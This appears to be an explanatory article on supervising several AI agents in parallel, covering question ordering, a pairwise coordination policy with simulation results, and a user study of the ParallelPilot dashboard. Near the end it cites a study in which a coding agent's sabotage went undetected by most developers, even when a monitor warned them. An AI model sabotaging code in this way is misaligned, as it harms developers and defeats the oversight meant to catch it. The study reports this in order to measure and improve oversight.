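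When several questions are waiting, a person or software must choose which comes next. Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to choose among robots, using the example of a security guard with many cameras. The display can show each camera in turn, which takes the guard no effort, but a fast intruder may get past while another camera is showing. The guard can choose from an overview, which takes longer as the number of cameras grows. Or software can pick the camera with the most movement, but on a windy night it will often pick one showing trees. A poor automatic choice can be worse than taking turns, and people may need longer to catch up if they don't know why the software chose that robot.

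A reasonable way to rank questions is to divide how much each minute of delay matters by how many minutes the answer takes, and start with the highest result. Suppose a minute's delay matters three times as much for the invoice agent as for the contract agent, but the invoice question takes ten minutes to answer and the contract question takes one. Answering the invoice question first gives a total weighted delay of 3 × 10 + 1 × 11 = 41. Answering the contract question first gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 11 = 34, so the less urgent question should go first.

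A request can also be important without being urgent. The prompt about deleting the old database is the most important request of the evening, but leaving the database in place until morning does almost no harm, so the owner can answer that prompt last and give it more thought.

If an agent might still find its own answer, the best order can depend on who else is waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with a person who is always available and three agents that have no other work:

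| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance of finding the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

These are the lowest expected costs for each choice of whom to answer first:

| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, because delaying A does a lot of harm, while delaying B by one period does little. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first. A has a 75% chance of finding its own answer while the person helps B, and the person could then go straight to C. If the person answered A first, B and C would probably both still need answers.

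A score computed separately for each task can't produce both results. Neither A nor B changes between the two cases, but A would need the higher score in one and B in the other.

Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random groups of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the better order of the other two in 2.0% of groups and changed which agent the person should answer first in only 0.8%. For someone with three agents, a simple ranking will nearly always work.

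### What coordination adds

Working out the best plan for many agents quickly becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which calculates the best plan for each task alone and for every pair of tasks that share a person. Comparing the plan for a pair with the plans for its two tasks alone shows how much the tasks delay each other. For instance, if the person is available half the time and two blocked tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the task with the lower penalty waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds up these penalties for all the pairs and chooses the next step with the lowest expected total.

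In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy cost only 0.07% more than the best possible plan on average. It also did much better than three common rules:

| Compared with | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Always asking, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always asking, in random order | 30.6% |
| Finishing other work, searching once, then asking | 28.7% |
| The same kind of planning, but ignoring delays between tasks | 1.1% |

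Most of the saving therefore comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, and very little from coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more in large groups: in a separate set of simulations, the figure for coordination rose to 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out groups of four purchasing tasks, none of which specified the longest acceptable delivery time. A script played the person. When the person was available in only a quarter of the periods and searches were expensive, coordination saved 11.2% over planning that ignored the other tasks. With coordination, the agents searched more and asked 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0. In the other three settings, coordination saved 0% to 2.5%. Results varied widely across the ten groups in each setting, but the model itself predicted a 9.4% saving in the first setting,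 so the advantage there is probably not just luck.

All of these savings depend on generous assumptions: that answers and anything an agent finds are always correct, and that the planner knows how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When the planner underestimated availability by 20 percentage points, its cost in the worst case was 10.3% above the best possible, and planning that ignored other tasks did better. The savings also assume that agents never act on a guess, though the expected-loss rule would often recommend doing so.

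The person in the model answers one question per period and may be absent in the next. Owners are more likely to answer all the waiting questions in one sitting, so the order hardly matters. The model also assumes that every answer takes the same effort, whatever the person did before it. In practice, two questions about the database are easier to answer together than with an invoice question between them, because the owner has to catch up on the migration only once.

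### More work, but no more control

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with the problems developers had described. Before the agents start, it shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests how to divide them up. While the agents work, a dashboard shows what each one is doing, and a card blinks if an agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. The developer answers in the agent's own window.

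Sixteen developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, used coding agents on two small applications, once with ParallelPilot and once without, in varying order. They had 20 minutes per application to complete six tickets (written requests for changes).

| Average result | Without | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
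| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Context-switching, not progressing" (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7)* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7)* | 3.94 | 4.13 |

*Difference not statistically significant.

Throughput rose by 63%. The gain was smaller for people who finished all six tickets both times. They took 22% less time with ParallelPilot, but they were probably the fastest developers and had less to gain. The experiment tested ParallelPilot as a whole, so some of the improvement may come from the AI-generated plan rather than the dashboard. Long and colleagues tested their own tool on developers from their own company. The blocks were too short for people to forget much about what each agent was doing.

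Sixteen people are too few to rule out a small improvement in control, but any improvement was clearly much smaller than the one in noticing when agents needed help. Participants' explanations suggest why. A blinking card shows that an agent has stopped, but the developer still has to understand its code before correcting it. An agent that is doing the wrong thing without stopping doesn't trigger a card. Some also said that checking each agent by hand had helped them remember what it was doing. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to inspect the work in depth.

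Faster agents leave less time to check each result. With ParallelPilot, a ticket was finished about every 2.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 minutes without it. Someone who needs three minutes to review a ticket could keep up only at the slower pace. The developers in the experiment didn't have to review any code, so the 63% figure excludes work that most companies would want done.

Warning people about a problem may not be enough to make them act on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

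A dashboard like this mainly shortens the time an agent waits unnoticed and the time a person spends choosing where to look. It does less to reduce the time they need to understand the work. Long and colleagues suggest giving developers a short path from each status card to the code, decisions and evidence behind it. If that cut context recovery from three minutes to one in the earlier example, fan-out would rise from about 4 to 5, and the owner would know more about each agent's work before answering.
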